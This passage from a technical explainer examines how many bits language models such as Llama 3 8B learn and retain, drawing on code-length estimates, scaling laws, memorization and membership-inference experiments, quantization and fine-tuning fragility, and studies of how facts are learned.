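The estimate is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens and then stays at 3, the estimate is 3.5 million bits, however long training continues. Random data give a flat curve, so the estimate is zero. The estimate is small for a simple pattern, because the loss drops steeply, and large when the loss declines slowly over many tokens.

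Finzi and colleagues recommend this estimate for rough comparisons, since anyone with a loss curve can calculate it, but they explain why it isn't rigorous. The subtraction relies on a theorem about the shortest possible descriptions. The code lengths of real networks are only upper bounds on those, and the difference between two upper bounds isn't necessarily an upper bound on the true difference. Suppose the shortest description of the data and model together takes 100 bits and the shortest description of the data given the model takes 95, so the model accounts for 5 bits. Codes of 101 and 100 bits would be close to those minimums, but subtracting them would give the model only 1 bit. The theorem also ignores computing time, so it doesn't guarantee that the shorter description of the model would run within the limit T.

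In practice, though, the estimate tends to be too high, because it counts slow learning as information. For example, a rule might take 1,000 bits to state and save a hundredth of a bit per token, but a network might learn it only after 10 billion tokens. The estimate would add a hundredth of a bit for every token before that point, or 100 million bits in all.

### Applying the estimate to Llama 3 8B

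A scaling law can stand in for the loss curve of a large training run. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the final losses of several hundred models. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the loss in nats per token is

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the fitted constants, including B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. The formula is usually called the Chinchilla law, after the model DeepMind trained to test it.

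Finzi and colleagues combine this law with the prequential estimate. They treat L(N, u) as the loss after u tokens of a single run, which is already an approximation, because the law describes where separate runs end. Subtracting the final loss removes E and the term for model size, since neither changes during the run. The area that remains is

∫₀ᴰ (B/uᵇ − B/Dᵇ) du = B D¹⁻ᵇ/(1 − b) − B D¹⁻ᵇ = B D¹⁻ᵇ × b/(1 − b) nats.

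For D = 15 trillion tokens, D^0.72 is about 3.07 × 10⁹. Multiplying by 410.7 and by 0.28/0.72 gives 4.9 × 10¹¹ nats, or about 7 × 10¹¹ bits.

That is 88 bits for each of Llama 3 8B's parameters, more than twenty times the estimated capacity of 3.6 bits. Each weight takes up only 16 bits, so the finished weights can't hold that much information. Either the model's real loss curve flattened much sooner than the law predicts, or the area counts far more bits than the weights retained, and probably both are true.

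One sign of a problem is that the formula no longer includes the number of parameters, so it would give the same 7 × 10¹¹ bits for a network with 8 million parameters. This is because, under the law, extra data reduce the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. That may be a fair approximation for models trained on a typical amount of data, but it can't hold for a small network that has no capacity left.

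The estimate is also very sensitive to small errors. Spread over 15 trillion tokens, 7 × 10¹¹ bits is an average of only 0.047 bits per token above the final loss. For the total to fit within the model's capacity, the average would have to be below 0.002. A law that predicts losses well enough to plan a training run can still be far too imprecise for this calculation.

The constants are uncertain. Finzi and colleagues use a less rounded exponent, 0.285, which lowers the result to about 6.2 × 10¹¹ bits. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the original data from the published plots and found that the published constants didn't fit that data. They traced the problem partly to rounding and partly to a fitting procedure that stopped too early. The published uncertainty ranges were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments,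 but Hoffmann and colleagues probably ran fewer than 500.

Llama 3 8B is also far from the models the law was designed for. The law is meant to find the best way to divide a fixed computing budget between parameters and data, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla matched that ratio, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, while Llama 3 8B trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the law fits a full set of runs well, but that when researchers fit it only to runs that used little computation, its predictions for larger runs get worse as the gap in computation grows. Llama 3 8B used only slightly more computation than Chinchilla, so applying the law to it requires a different kind of extrapolation, to a small model trained on an enormous amount of data.

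At 20 tokens per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model would train on 160 billion tokens, and the same formula would give an estimate of 2.7 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 3.4 per parameter. That much information would just fit in its parameters, but the model would then be nearly full after about 1% of the data Meta used. A stricter method gives a much lower figure.

### Letting the student propose the data

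In July 2026, Qiu and colleagues published requential coding, which changes what Alice sends. A prequential code reproduces the exact training data, so it uses bits on every unpredictable detail. But training a network doesn't require those particular details. For example, if Alice and Bob want a model to learn how often a coin lands heads, any typical sequence of flips will work as well as the one Alice recorded.

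Requential coding uses two networks, a student and a teacher. The student is the model that Bob will end up with. Only Alice has the teacher, which has usually trained on real data and is somewhat ahead of the student. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Alice and Bob have identical copies of the student and the same random seed. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches, which are the same on both sides.
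2. Alice uses the teacher to select one of the candidates. Her selection rule ensures that, over many repetitions, the accepted batches have the same distribution as batches the teacher would have written itself.
3. She sends Bob the number of the accepted candidate.
4. Bob regenerates that candidate from the seed. Both of them train their copies of the student on it, and the next step begins.

Bob ends up with the trained student without ever receiving the teacher, the weights or any real data.

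Suppose the student thinks that the next letter is equally likely to be A or B, while the teacher gives A a probability of 3/4. A simple selection rule is to accept every A and one in every three Bs. The accepted letters are then A three times out of four, as the teacher would have it, and most of the time Alice accepts the first or second candidate. With more efficient rules and large batches, the cost approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks, which for a teacher Q and a student P is

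KL(Q‖P) = sum over x of Q(x) log₂ [Q(x)/P(x)].

Here the divergence equals 0.75 × log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.5, or about 0.19 bits. Sending a specific letter with the student's own code would take 1 bit. If the two networks agree completely, the divergence is zero and Alice can always accept the first candidate, however random the text is. The message therefore uses almost no bits for unpredictable details, only for what the teacher has learned and the student hasn't.

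The total code length is the sum of these divergences over all steps, plus a small overhead for each batch. Because the teacher improves along with the student, the code doesn't include the student's full distance from the final model at every step, as the prequential estimate does. Qiu and colleagues shorten the code further by averaging recent versions of the teacher, which removes some random variation between training steps. They also occasionally reset the teacher to the student's current state and train it on real data until it regains its previous loss. The new teacher predicts as well as the old one but usually differs less from the student.

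Nobody could send a large model this way, because the number of candidates Alice has to examine grows exponentially with the divergence. A batch with a divergence of 1,000 bits would require about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. But measuring the code's length only requires drawing batches directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences, which takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. Qiu and colleagues prove that a code of roughly that length exists and that Bob could decode it in about the same time as an ordinary training run, which the prequential estimate can't guarantee.

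The guarantee applies to the student, not the teacher. A model trained in the ordinary way has to be the teacher, and the student is an imperfect copy of it.

### How short the codes are

Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on networks with about 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens of text or images. Requential coding used between one and two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than prequential coding. They deliberately favored quantization in the comparison by assuming that rounding every weight to 4 bits would do no damage.

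| Description of a 100-million-parameter model | What the receiver gets | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential code | The exact training data, in order | More than 3.2 × 10⁹ |
| Weights at 32 bits | Every weight | 3.2 × 10⁹ |
| Weights at 4 bits | Every weight, rounded | 4 × 10⁸ |
| Requential code | A choice among the student's own samples at each step | Less than 4 × 10⁸ |

The prequential code is longer than the model's uncompressed weights, so it is useless as a description of the model. Subtracting the code length of the data, as in the area estimate, gives a much smaller figure, but one still well above the length of the requential code.

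For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the requential code takes about 1 bit per parameter. Except among the smallest models, this rate falls as models grow, following a power law. The largest language models in these experiments had about a billion parameters, and extrapolating to 8 billion suggests a rate somewhat below 1 bit per parameter.

The total length can also shrink as models grow. In one set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues measured how many bits larger models needed to match the final loss of a small model. The number fell steadily as the number of parameters rose about a hundredfold. Averaging the predictions of up to eight networks had the same effect, even though it multiplied the number of weights by up to eight. Measuring length by storing each weight could not show this decrease, because a larger model takes more space even at one bit per weight.

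Larger models learn more from each token, so they reach a given loss after less training, and the divergences have less time to add up. Part of the advantage comes from the extra computation Bob does with a larger model. Qiu and colleagues think smaller models might compress further if the method spent as much computation on them, for example by using a larger model to encode their training data. The result therefore shows that a bigger network can have a shorter description, but not that the function a small network has learned is inherently more complicated.

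Short codes also limit how much a model can have memorized. If a model's code is short compared with the data, a theorem guarantees that its loss on new text can't be much higher than its loss on the training text. For a 247-million-parameter model trained on single characters, Qiu and colleagues guarantee a gap of at most 0.26 nats per character, and the guarantee improves with model size. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the code grew faster than the training loss fell. The best guarantee came after about one pass, which fits the idea that later passes mostly added details specific to that text.

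### Bits learned per token

A model that learns one bit per parameter from 20 training tokens per parameter learns 0.05 bits per token, or one bit from about every 15 words of English. By comparison, each token contains 2.6 bits of content that Llama 3 8B cannot predict, and writing the token down takes 17 bits.

The rate applies only to that ratio of data to parameters. At 0.05 bits per token, Llama 3 8B would have learned 7.5 × 10¹¹ bits from its 15 trillion tokens, which is impossible for the same reason as the scaling-law figure. The table compares the estimates for an 8-billion-parameter model.

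| Basis of the estimate | Tokens per parameter | Bits per parameter | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requential code | 20 | About 1 | 0.05 |
| Area under the Chinchilla law | 20 | 3.4 | 0.17 |
| Area under the Chinchilla law | 1,875 | 88 | 0.047 |
| Measured capacity, completely full | 1,875 | 3.6 | 0.002 |

The last row is an upper limit on how much Llama 3 8B can have retained, about one bit per 500 tokens averaged over its whole training run. It presumably learned much faster than that at the beginning, when every page contained common words and grammar it hadn't yet learned, and much more slowly toward the end.

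The missing row of the first table can now be filled in roughly. At 1 bit per parameter, Llama 3 8B would have learned about 8 × 10⁹ bits after 160 billion tokens. It went on to train on nearly a hundred times as many tokens, but it couldn't have retained more than about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits of any kind. The learnable structure it absorbed is therefore probably between several billion and 30 billion bits, or about one to four gigabytes. The lower figure is less certain, because it comes from much smaller models and a better code might describe the same model in fewer bits.

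Running requential coding on all 15 trillion tokens wouldn't necessarily show how much information the final model holds. The code gets longer with every training step, so its length includes information the model learned and later forgot. Qiu and colleagues leave open how to remove forgotten information from the code. A model trained on far more data than it can store may have learned much more during training than it still knows at the end.

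## What happens when the data exceed the model's capacity?

Llama 3 8B's training text has over a thousand times more unpredictable content than the model can hold. Once a network is full of random strings, it gains nothing from more of them, because they have no patterns in common. A network that can't store every passage of real text can still learn patterns that many passages share. Morris and colleagues repeated their capacity experiments on web text to find out when networks learn these shared patterns.

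### From memorization to generalization

Morris and colleagues cut text from FineWeb into strings of 64 tokens and trained small networks on datasets of increasing size. FineWeb's makers had already removed duplicate documents, but different documents can share a stretch of 64 tokens, so 1–2% of the strings were still duplicates. Morris and colleagues removed those too. Otherwise the same string could have been in both the training and the test data, and recall of a memorized string would have been counted as successful prediction of new text.

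To separate memorized text from text that general knowledge makes predictable, they used a second network, the reference model, and calculated

unintended memorization of a string = code length under the reference model − the shorter of the two code lengths.

The two code lengths are the numbers of bits that the reference model and the tested network take to encode the same string. If the reference model takes 250 bits and the tested network takes 150, the network has memorized 100 bits. If the tested network takes 270 bits instead, the measured memorization is zero.

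The measured amount of unintended memorization depends on the reference model. One reference was a network of the same size as the tested one, trained on the full dataset. Another, called the oracle, was the model that predicted the text best, and it could have many more parameters. A network's unintended memorization measured against the oracle rose with the size of the dataset and then fell. A network trained on a small dataset predicted its training strings better than the oracle did. A network trained on a large dataset had learned more about text in general but predicted worse than the oracle on average. Part of the fall therefore comes from the comparison itself, because a small network may still remember a few details of a string that the oracle predicts better overall.

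The loss on new text got worse as the dataset approached the network's capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. Others had already observed this pattern, called double descent, but Morris and colleagues measured both the dataset and the capacity in bits and found that the improvement begins where the two are equal. In their experiments, this happened at roughly 100,000 strings, depending on the size of the network. That is about what we would expect from the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, since a network with 7 million parameters can hold about 25 million bits, and 100,000 strings would fill it if each contained around 250 bits of unpredictable content.

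Loss on new text can fall without the network learning much about language. A network that has memorized its training strings tends to be overconfident, because it assigns high probability to a memorized continuation even where a new text continues differently. When there are more strings than it can memorize, it becomes less confident, so each mistake adds less to the loss. This would lower the test loss even on random strings. Web text also has patterns the networks can learn, but the two causes can't be separated from the shape of the loss curve alone.

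### Recovering and recognizing training text

Morris and colleagues tested extraction by giving each network the first 32 tokens of a training string and checking whether it produced the rest exactly. Networks trained on the smallest datasets completed every string. The success rate fell as the datasets grew, but it leveled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for 10,000 strings the networks had never seen. Some strings are predictable enough to complete without having read them, and these account for essentially all the successes on the largest datasets.

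The result applies to the average string in a collection without duplicates, so a large model may still be able to reproduce a text that occurs many times in its training data.

A similar transition appears in diffusion models for text, which learn to restore passages after some tokens have been replaced with random ones. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that their perplexity starts very low on small datasets, rises as the data grow, and falls again when the models begin to generalize. Their restoration rates for training passages and unseen passages also converge. The transition evidently doesn't depend on predicting tokens one after another.

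Recognizing a training text is easier than extracting it. In a membership-inference attack, an outsider tries to determine whether the model trained on a given text. Morris and colleagues used the simplest version, which classifies a text as training data if the model's loss on it is below a chosen cutoff. In some cases the attack scored 0.97 even though the extraction rate was zero.

The score is F1, which combines the fraction of yes answers that are correct with the fraction of training texts the attack finds. Morris and colleagues fitted the formula

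F1 = ½ [1 + c₁ σ(c₂(r + c₃))], with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where r is the size of the dataset relative to the model's capacity and the fitted constants are c₁ = 1.34, c₂ = −0.034 and c₃ = −33.14. They print the ratio the other way up, as capacity over data. With these constants, however, that version would make the attack more successful as the data grow, which is the opposite of what they observed. With r as defined here, the score falls toward 0.5 for very large datasets, which they treat as the level of guessing. The formula is only a rough fit, since it gives slightly more than 1, the highest possible score, when r is zero.

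They then tested the fit on two networks larger than those used to make it. For each network, they calculated how many strings should produce a score of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.95, then trained the network on that many.

| Parameters | Training strings | Tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
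| 124 million | 13.6 million | 7 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 billion | 18.9 million | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 billion | 76.8 million | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 billion | 170.7 million | 7 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Morris and colleagues describe the predictions as generally accurate to within 1.5 percentage points. At a predicted score of 0.75, where the curve is steepest, the predictions were off by 4 points for the larger network and 9 for the smaller one. The formula still gets the overall trend right, as the attack works well at about one token per parameter and barely works at seven.

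Llama 3 8B was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, so the formula predicts a score of 0.5. This prediction applies to an average text and an attack that uses only the loss. An attack could score higher if it used more information or targeted unusual or repeated texts.

### Does a model have to fill up first?

Morris and colleagues suggest that double descent occurs because a network that runs out of capacity has to generalize. While it has room, it can lower its training loss by storing each example separately. Once it is full, it can improve further only by storing information that serves several examples at once. Storing a pattern shared by a thousand strings takes much less capacity than storing each string separately, and the pattern also helps the network predict strings it hasn't seen.

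This fits their experiments, but data repeat far less often when a large model is pretrained. A network trained on 100,000 strings sees each one about 20,000 times, while a large model sees most of its data only once or a few times. The double-descent curve also compares separate networks, each trained to the end on a dataset of a different size. It doesn't describe a single network that first memorizes and later generalizes.

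A large model can't follow that sequence. The first 12 billion tokens of Llama 3 8B's training data, less than a tenth of a percent of the total, contain about as much unpredictable content as the model can hold. To fill up with memorized text by that point, the model would have had to store nearly all of that content after one reading. In Song and Ye's experiments, small networks needed dozens of passes to store even data that would fill only a tenth of their capacity.

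The requential code lengths support the same conclusion. At 20 tokens per parameter, the models that Qiu and colleagues measured had absorbed only about 2% of the bits needed to store their training text in full. The models could predict new text even though their codes were well below the measured capacity, so they generalized without first reaching that capacity.

A simpler mechanism could produce generalization in a single pass through the data. Each batch shifts the weights slightly. Recurring patterns, such as grammar, repeatedly shift them in a similar direction, while the details of one page shift them once, and later batches may partly undo that shift. The network would then retain mostly shared patterns even when it has plenty of spare capacity.

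In one small experiment, both model capacity and the number of training updates affected memorization. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) tests models that generate graphs (networks of points and links) as sequences of tokens. A small model trained on 128 tokens per parameter had a memorization score of 0.32, while a model with 3.4 times as many parameters, trained on 9 tokens per parameter, scored 0.20. When training lasted equally long, larger models memorized more.

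Song and Ye study grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later learns the general rule. They treat it as a competition between the time needed to memorize and the time needed to generalize. Memorization slows sharply as the data take up more of the network's capacity. On this account, limited capacity still favors shared patterns, but a network can learn the rule before it memorizes the data even when it has capacity left.

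### Are the weights of real models full?

Qiu and colleagues write that developers typically train modern models far short of their capacity. They cite two scaling-law papers for this, which measure loss rather than stored bits. Qiu and colleagues' own code lengths are better evidence, but Llama 3 8B was trained on more than 90 times as many tokens per parameter as the models behind the 1-bit figure.

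In their experiments with small models trained well past that ratio, the requential code lost most of its advantage over an idealized code that uses 4 bits per weight. This could mean that the small models were close to capacity. But because the requential code includes forgotten information, a length of 4 bits per parameter doesn't show that the finished weights contain that much.

Loss can keep falling whether or not a model has spare capacity. A model with spare capacity can improve by adding information, while a full model can improve by replacing information of little use with a pattern that occurs more often.

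Other researchers have studied how easily changes to the weights damage a model. If information about the data filled every weight, a small change anywhere might destroy some of it. A model with unused capacity should be more robust.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tested this with quantization. They trained networks with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, up to almost 1,000 tokens per parameter, and rounded the weights after training. The damage followed the formula

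extra loss = C × (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) × e^(−P/g),

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits left in each weight, and C, a, b and g are fitted constants. Since a and b came out similar, the damage depends approximately on tokens per parameter. Removing bits from each weight increases it exponentially. With enough training data and few enough bits, further pretraining made the rounded model worse, although the unrounded model kept improving.

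Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so rounding them does more harm. They offer this as an intuition and didn't measure the information.

Fine-tuning can cause similar damage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining and trained each on conversations meant to teach it to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was the best before fine-tuning. Afterward, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a test of science questions. Overall, it had dropped to the level of a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

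They found no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. We would expect this if limited capacity caused the decline, because a larger model takes longer to fill, but we would also expect it if the cause were anything else that depends on tokens per parameter.

Springer and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of networks with 15 to 90 million parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a network had trained. They explain this with a simple mathematical model in which a two-layer linear network learns one feature of the data after another, from the strongest to the weakest. If someone adds noise of variance γ² to weights in d × d matrices, learning the nth feature, of strength sₙ, changes the loss of the noisy network by at least

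(2dγ² − sₙ) × sₙ.

Learning the feature improves the network's predictions, which lowers the loss by sₙ², but the noise then disrupts that feature too, which adds 2dγ²sₙ. Once the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², learning another one makes the noisy network worse. This happens even though the network has enough weights to represent every feature exactly, so a network can become more fragile as it learns more, regardless of how much capacity is left.

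### Fragility without fullness

Later work found that much of the damage from rounding depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step shifts the weights. Developers usually lower it toward the end of pretraining so the weights can settle. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, rounded the weights in saved versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. One model, SmolLM3, has 3 billion parameters and was trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. The damage rose early in its training, stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens, and then rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate.

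Tokens per parameter alone can't explain the damage from rounding, because SmolLM3 passed Llama 3 8B's ratio while its damage was still level. That level stretch doesn't show that the model had spare capacity. If the damage measured stored information, the model could have been full from early on, and the later jump in damage would need another explanation.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiments with two learning-rate schedules. When the rate declined gradually throughout training, the damage grew with the amount of data, as before. When the rate stayed constant and dropped only at the end, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter network and not at all in a 160-million-parameter one. The remaining growth in the smaller network could be an effect of capacity.

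The learning rate also affects how much a model forgets during fine-tuning. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, consider whether a model with limited capacity has to lose some of its old knowledge to fit new data. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters at different learning rates. Models trained at higher rates lost more of their earlier abilities even when they fitted the new examples equally well, so the space needed for the new data can't account for the difference.

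Rofin and colleagues attribute the fragility of long-trained models to sharpness, meaning how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. In SmolLM3, sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant. When the learning rate fell, sharpness rose and the model began to forget more during fine-tuning. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, changed sharpness deliberately. Their training method moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the update there, and applies it to the original weights. This favors weights that still predict well when changed slightly. They trained 60-million-parameter networks on 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per parameter. After fine-tuning on computer code, the loss on general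 text rose by about 0.1 with this method and 0.5 with ordinary training. The advantage remained among networks with the same loss before fine-tuning.

They then used the method for 50 billion tokens of mid-training on a billion-parameter OLMo model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. Rounding the weights to 4 bits reduced this model's benchmark performance by 40% less than it did for a version with ordinary mid-training. The model also forgot less after fine-tuning on three of four datasets, the exception being a music dataset. Before rounding or fine-tuning, the two versions had similar average scores of 42.9 and 43.2. Models that perform about equally well after the same amount of training can therefore differ greatly in fragility, so fragility is a poor measure of how much of a model's capacity is in use.

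Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues cite an old argument that flat solutions need fewer bits to specify than sharp ones. If a weight can move by a tenth without harming the predictions, it takes fewer digits to write down than one that can move by only a thousandth. The steep rise in sharpness at the end of pretraining could therefore mean that the weights must be recorded more precisely. But the extra precision might reflect how the network arranges its knowledge rather than new information about the training data.

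None of these experiments measured how many bits a long-trained model has stored or how many more it could store. A direct test would be to continue training such a model on random strings, along with samples of its original data, and measure how many bits of the strings it can memorize before its predictions of ordinary text get worse. If it could memorize almost none, its weights would be close to full under that training procedure.

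## Why are some facts and skills cheaper to learn than others?

A network needs enough examples to learn each bit of information, and then enough capacity to keep it while later training changes the same weights. Both requirements depend heavily on how often the information helps to predict a token.

If a rule about where English puts question marks takes 50 bits to store and saves 2 bits on each of a billion questions, each stored bit saves 40 million bits of code length. The founding year of a small university takes about 9 bits to store, and if the training data mention it three times, each stored bit saves at most 3 bits. The rule is also much easier to learn because nearly every batch contains questions, while mentions of the university may be many thousands of batches apart.

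How hard something is to learn doesn't always match how much of the model's capacity it takes up. A long poem that appears on thousands of websites is easy to learn but takes up a lot of capacity, while a rule of arithmetic might take up very little and still require a great many examples.

### How often a fact has to appear

Allen-Zhu and Li's biography networks stored about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact, and only twice as much after 1,000. One pass through the data can include many exposures to the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a single pass through Wikipedia might state the capital of the United States a thousand times, and a pass through a large web crawl a million times.

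Some network designs make facts harder to learn without greatly reducing how many the network can store. After 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as the Llama and Mistral architectures, but they nearly matched it after 1,000. Allen-Zhu and Li traced the difference to the gated feed-forward layers in the two newer designs, which multiply two sets of values together and are harder to train. Removing the feed-forward layers reduced storage after 100 exposures by a factor of more than 1.5.

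Part of the training needed to learn a fact happens only once and serves many facts. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a network with 44 million parameters on similar biographies and tested it on sentences with new wording. The network first learned which values were possible, such as the list of birthplaces. Its loss then plateaued for a long time at the level expected from knowing these lists but nothing about any individual. It began to connect names with facts only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

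During the plateau, the network was developing a way to recall facts. A transformer's attention layers carry information between positions in the text, and they have to learn to carry a person's name to the position just before the fact. Until they do, an error in predicting a birthplace mostly adjusts the weights based on irrelevant words.

Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by saving one network's attention patterns at different points in training and imposing them on a new network throughout its training. With patterns from after the plateau, the new network had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training worked worse than those of an untrained network, because at that stage the network attends mostly to the words that indicate what kind of fact is coming and little to the name.

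Once the recall mechanism exists, the network can use it for other people too, which is why uneven data can speed up learning. When some people appeared more often than others, the network got through the plateau sooner, although it then took longer to learn about the rare people. Training on a small group first and then on everyone avoided much of this trade-off and left the network with more knowledge than a fixed uneven distribution did.

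### How junk data crowd out useful facts

Web text contains many details that nobody needs a model to store, such as product serial numbers. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by mixing two sets of biographies. One eighth of the training tokens described a limited group of people whose facts counted as useful. The other seven eighths were junk, drawn from biographies of 100 million other people.

The network saw each person in the junk data too rarely to learn much about them. With 200,000 useful people, for example, 100 exposures to each make 20 million useful biographies. There are seven times as many junk biographies, or 140 million, which is only one or two per junk person. Allen-Zhu and Li give a figure of 0.2, apparently because they leave out the factor of seven, but either number is far too low for learning the facts.

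Junk still reduced the useful knowledge the network stored by up to 20 times, even though each person in the useful data had 100 exposures and the whole run was eight times as long as one without junk. The table converts the reported losses into approximate bits per parameter, taking the result for 100 exposures without junk as 1.

| Other seven eighths of the data | Exposures to each useful fact | Useful bits per parameter |
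|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| None | 1,000 | 2 |
| Biographies of 100 million people | 100 | 0.05 |
| Biographies of 100 million people | 300 | 0.33 |
| Biographies of 100 million people | 600 | 0.67 |
| Biographies of 100 million people | 1,000 | 0.77 |
| Biographies of 1,000 people | 100 | 1 |
| Biographies of 100 million people, with a label on useful text | 100 | 0.5 |
| Biographies of 100 million people, with a label on useful text | 300 | 1 |

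Longer training recovers much of the loss, but not all of it. After 1,000 exposures, the network trained with junk data still stored less than a network trained without junk for 100 exposures, and well under half as much as one trained without junk for 1,000.

Junk text about only 1,000 people did no measurable harm, although it took up the same share of the tokens as junk about 100 million people. The network probably learns the repetitive text quickly, after which its predictions are nearly right and further examples barely change the weights. Text about 100 million people keeps producing errors, and each error changes weights that may also store useful facts.

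Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, prove a related result for a simplified network that learns several regression tasks at once. If δ is the part of the common tasks that the network hasn't yet learned, and λ is the strength of their strongest feature, weighted by frequency, then

size of the common tasks' update ≤ 2√(λδ).

As δ approaches zero, the common tasks stop disturbing the weights. The theorem explains why text that a network can't learn might do more damage than text it has learned completely, though it doesn't cover transformers or random biographies.

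The most practical result is that labeling useful text helps a network store its facts despite junk in the training data. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, junk reduced the amount stored after 100 exposures by a factor of 2 instead of 20. With the token, the network stored as much after 300 exposures as it had after 100 without junk. Developers could get a similar effect by writing a page's domain name, such as wikipedia.org, at the top of its text. They wouldn't have to mark which domains are valuable, because the network can learn from the data which domain names precede facts that recur.

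Allen-Zhu and Li didn't examine how the label works inside the network. The network may learn to use its recall mechanism only after the label and to make low-confidence predictions elsewhere. Errors on junk would then have less effect on the weights that hold useful facts.

### Why there are thresholds

A network with limited capacity may learn almost nothing from a source until the source's share of the data passes a threshold. For example, suppose a network can store 10 million bits and trains on a mixture of web pages and a collection of facts. The first million bits of web patterns stored would save 120 million bits of code length, the second million would save 60 million, the third 40 million, and the nth 120/n million. The facts contain 5 million bits, and each fact appears f times, so every million bits of facts stored would save f million bits.

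The network saves the most bits by filling its capacity with whatever saves the most per stored bit. The tenth million bits of web patterns saves 12 million bits, or 12 per stored bit. A fact that appears only 10 times saves at most 10 per stored bit, so if every fact is that rare, storing none of them saves the most.

| Capacity | Appearances of each fact | Bits used for web patterns | Bits used for facts |
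|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million bits | 10 | 10 million | 0 |
| 10 million bits | 16 | 7 million | 3 million |
| 10 million bits | 25 | 5 million | 5 million |
| 20 million bits | 10 | 15 million | 5 million |

The smaller network should store none of the facts if each appears fewer than 12 times and all of them if each appears more than 20 times. The change is abrupt because the facts are equally common, so they become worth storing at nearly the same point. Doubling the capacity lowers the threshold because the larger network has room left after storing the most useful web patterns. A developer who tested the mixture on the small network could wrongly conclude that the fact collection would be useless for the large one.

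Training doesn't calculate this allocation, but it reduces average loss, which favors the same outcome. In the simplified network that Huang and colleagues analyze, the rule is exact. Each task consists of features of different strengths, and a feature's utility is

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature.

A network with room for N features minimizes its loss by keeping the N with the highest utility, which is a feature's strength multiplied by its task's share of the data. Suppose the features of every task have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. If one task makes up 10% of the data and another 0.25%, the sixth feature of the common task has a utility of about 0.0028, and the strongest feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.0025. The network should therefore learn six features of the common task before any of the rare one. Huang and colleagues trained such networks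 on 32 tasks, and the results matched this rule. Training for ten times as long didn't improve the loss.

### Grammar first, then facts by frequency

Real text combines a limited set of grammatical patterns with a very long list of facts, most of them rare. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, model this with a random process that picks a fact and a grammar that then turns it into a sentence. The grammar has a fixed number of parameters, but the list of facts keeps growing.

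Facts that have already appeared often are more likely to appear again. When the process generates sentence number n, the probabilities are

known fact k: (nₖ − α)/(n − 1 + β)

new fact: (β + αK)/(n − 1 + β),

where nₖ is the number of earlier sentences about fact k, K is the number of different facts so far, and α and β are constants. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, suppose the first 100 sentences cover 20 facts. The next sentence has an 11% chance of introducing a new fact. It has a 29% chance of repeating a fact that has appeared 30 times, but only a 0.5% chance of repeating one that has appeared once.

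Pan and colleagues then calculate how quickly an ideal learner could improve. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its average extra code length per sentence after N sentences is at most on the order of

A/N¹⁻ᵅ + B/N,

where A depends on the facts and B on the grammar. With α = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in data shrinks the grammar term by a factor of 100 and the fact term by only 10. The learner therefore masters the grammar early and spends most of its training on facts. This is an upper bound for an ideal learner under simplified assumptions, so it can't predict exactly when a real model learns either one.

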